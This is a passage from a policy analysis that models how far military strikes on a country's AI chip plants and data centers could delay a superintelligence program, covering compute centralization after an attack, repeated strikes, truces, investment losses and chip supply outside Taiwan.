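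The strike model finds no delay above three years for an attack in the last year before superintelligence, for two reasons. Few of the chips that matter are still to be made, so cutting production achieves little by itself. The software is also improving much faster than before, because AI does most of the research. If a program's algorithms improved 30-fold a year, it could make up for a tenfold loss of compute in about eight months; at a sixfold rate, it would take 15 months. If AI research does not speed up in this way, a late attack on both existing chips and chip production could delay the program by more than three years.

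A strike would work best years before superintelligence, when a government has little evidence that a rival's program threatens it and would be starting a war based on a forecast. Once the evidence is strong, destroying chip plants would hardly delay the program, and the attacker would have to hit dozens of data centers on the rival's soil.

An early strike is even less likely because China may wait until it believes an American breakthrough is close. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, it is debatable whether Xi Jinping and other Chinese leaders believe that AGI is imminent. The article says Beijing could look for ways to slow American AI if it concluded that the United States was close to a true breakthrough. By then, striking the chip plants would probably do little to delay the American program.

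The state of the chip plants would also affect any truce that followed. In Gan's main example, a country that is six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that has just stopped. If both sides paused for two years while their compute kept growing, the follower would then need only 5.74 months, so each side would have less time to respond to cheating. A truce after a strike on data centers would have the same problem, because the plants would keep making chips for new data centers. If the plants were destroyed instead, compute would grow more slowly, and each side would have more time to react if the other broke the truce.

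### How centralization can cancel a strike

The cheapest response to an attack is for the government to centralize compute by transferring the country's surviving AI chips to its leading developer. In the strike model, that developer gets 90% of the surviving chips and 90% of those built later, and uses all of them for AI research and development.

Suppose the leading lab holds 25% of the country's compute and an attack destroys 90% of the national stock. If centralization then gives the lab 90% of what remains, it has 9% of the old national total, or 36% of its former compute. Without centralization, it would have kept only 10% of its former compute. If the attack hits only chip plants, the whole stock survives, and centralization raises the lab's share from 25% to 90%, a 3.6-fold gain.

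If a strike destroys a share d of the country's stock, a lab that held a share f of that stock and receives a share s of what survives ends up with s(1 − d)/f times its old compute. With these numbers, the attacker has to destroy more than 72% of the stock to leave the leading lab with less compute than it had before.

Multiplying the national total by 3.6 in the delay formula would account for this. The table compares the lab with where it would have been without a strike, holding a steady 25% of national compute.

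| Attack, followed by centralization | As much compute as before | Twice as much | Ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy 90% of the stock | 2 months late | 4 months early | 13 months early |
| Cut the flow by 90% for good | No delay | 9 months early | 8 months late |
| Do both | 13 months late | 13 months late | 13 months late |

A strike on data centers alone would therefore leave the leading lab ahead of schedule for any goal that needs much more compute than it has today. The strike model produces the same odd result for attacks on chip plants. For instance, China might blockade Taiwan to slow American AI, but frighten the US government into giving one lab more compute than it would ever have had in peacetime.

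Unlike this table, the model also diverts the leading lab's chips from serving customers, which initially takes 37% of its compute. If all of that compute went into research, the delay from the double attack would fall from 13 months to about 7. This is why centralization nearly neutralizes even the medium attack in the model.

A share of 25% is a little high for today but not unreasonable. OpenAI used about 14% of American compute at the end of 2025, if American companies own 80% of the world's total. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI suggest that OpenAI's compute would grow about fourfold in 2026, much faster than the industry's, which would raise its share to about a fifth. Centralization helps a lab more when its initial share is smaller. With centralization, a lab that started with 14% would have almost two thirds of its old compute after the country lost 90% of its stock.

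In practice the transfer would be slower and less complete than calculated. The country's chips belong to many companies and sit in buildings that were not designed to work together. Software written for Nvidia's chips must be adapted to run on Google's TPUs. A single training run might not be able to use all the new sites, though experiments and AI agents could. Banks, hospitals and other companies would lose most of the AI services they pay for, and the lab would lose that revenue. A government that believed it was in a race for survival might accept all this, but organizing the transfer would probably take months.

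Centralizing compute after a strike also helps only if the country has not already done it. If one lab already has most of the country's chips, there is no reserve to give it, so a strike that destroyed 90% of the chips would destroy 90% of that lab's compute. This could matter more for China than for the United States. In *Compute Forecast*, China unites its compute in a single national effort, and CSIS expects Beijing to build clusters of 100,000 chips or more so that at least one lab can come close to the best American ones. If China centralizes before an attack, its program will be stronger but easier to damage.

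A state can also centralize without being attacked, so the gains in the table come from steps that its government was unwilling to take in peacetime but might take after a strike.

### Coming back for the new data centers

An attacker can keep new chips from being used even if it cannot stop their production. In the formula, destroying 90% of new compute as soon as it is installed is the same as cutting the flow of new compute by 90%. Destroying 90% of the existing stock and then 90% of every addition would therefore cause the same 30-month delay as striking both the data centers and the plants.

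The maximal scenario combines both methods. The damaged plants ship only a tenth of the planned chips, and a tenth of those survive in data centers, leaving the country with 1% of its former flow. The formula gives a delay of about 60 months for all three goals, twice the delay from a single attack on stock and plants. The model's range is one to five years, with nearly the same upper limit, although its delays also depend on algorithms and the date of the strike.

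Continuing the strikes would be much harder than the first attack. The attacker would have to find each new site, often while it still looked like a warehouse in satellite images. Epoch AI's list of large data centers, which omits most small ones, grew by 13 between September and late November 2026. After the first attack, the victim would build smaller, better hidden and better defended halls. If the attacker found only half of the new compute, the delay would fall from 30 months to between 10 and 13 months.

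A long campaign is also the hardest to end. A government can present one night of strikes as a limited act and offer talks the next morning, but not while it bombs another country every month for years. A nuclear-armed victim of such a campaign would have strong reasons to escalate.

### Slower growth, investors and new plants

All these estimates depend on compute continuing to grow quickly. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which builds on the AI Futures Project's work, projects that growth will slow from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold a year by 2031, mainly because ASML cannot make enough EUV machines. At that pace the industry would need almost three years, instead of eight months, to replace 90% of the stock.

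Slower growth also lengthens the delay from plant strikes, but it changes the case for data center strikes most. An attacker that burns down a rival's data centers today destroys chips that the industry can replace within months, but in the early 2030s the same attack could destroy many years' worth of chip production. The common view that data centers are a poor target because new chips make up for the losses may therefore stop being true.

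The strike model also assumes that the victim rebuilds whatever the cost and keeps to its original schedule. Its author admits that private investors would be reluctant to pay for buildings that a foreign state has just shown it will bomb. The government would then have to decide whether to pay instead. The 99 sites on Epoch AI's list cost about $600 billion and hold about 46% of the world's compute. At that rate, replacing nine tenths of American compute would cost roughly $900 billion, close to a year of American military spending. The government could afford this in an emergency, but Congress would have to approve it quickly.

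Lost investment has the same effect as a cut in the flow. Suppose an attack destroys 90% of the stock, leaves every plant intact and frightens investors into paying for only half of the planned data centers. The delay in reaching the old level of compute rises from 8 months to 13. For twice that level it rises from 5 months to 11, and for ten times that level from 1 month to 10. Lost investment would therefore cause nearly all of the delay for distant goals. PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026) warns that trillions of dollars of investment in AI data centers face growing security risks. The evidence from the Gulf is mixed so far, and investors' reaction to attacks on the American or Chinese mainland is untested.

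Buildings and electricity could limit recovery too. Stratechery reports that early in 2026, TSMC's C.C. Wei thought the AI industry was short of chips, not power. If he was right, a strike on chip plants would hit the scarcest input. But a strike on data centers would make buildings and power the scarcest inputs instead. Sites under construction could take the next chips produced, since their owners had planned to fill them anyway. Filling them faster, or replacing the lost sites as well, would require power that is already scarce.

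Cutting 90% of the chip supply, as assumed here, will become harder as plants open outside Taiwan. If American and other surviving plants could supply 40% of the planned chips, a permanent loss of the rest would delay the doubling of compute by 7 months and the tenfold goal by 11, instead of the 22 and 29 months under a 90% cut. The United States is unlikely to have that much backup before the end of the decade, because its main packaging plants will not start opening until 2028.

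A plant strike would therefore delay the program less the later it came. The program gets closer each year to having all the chips it needs, and from 2028 the remaining supply should also get harder to cut each year.
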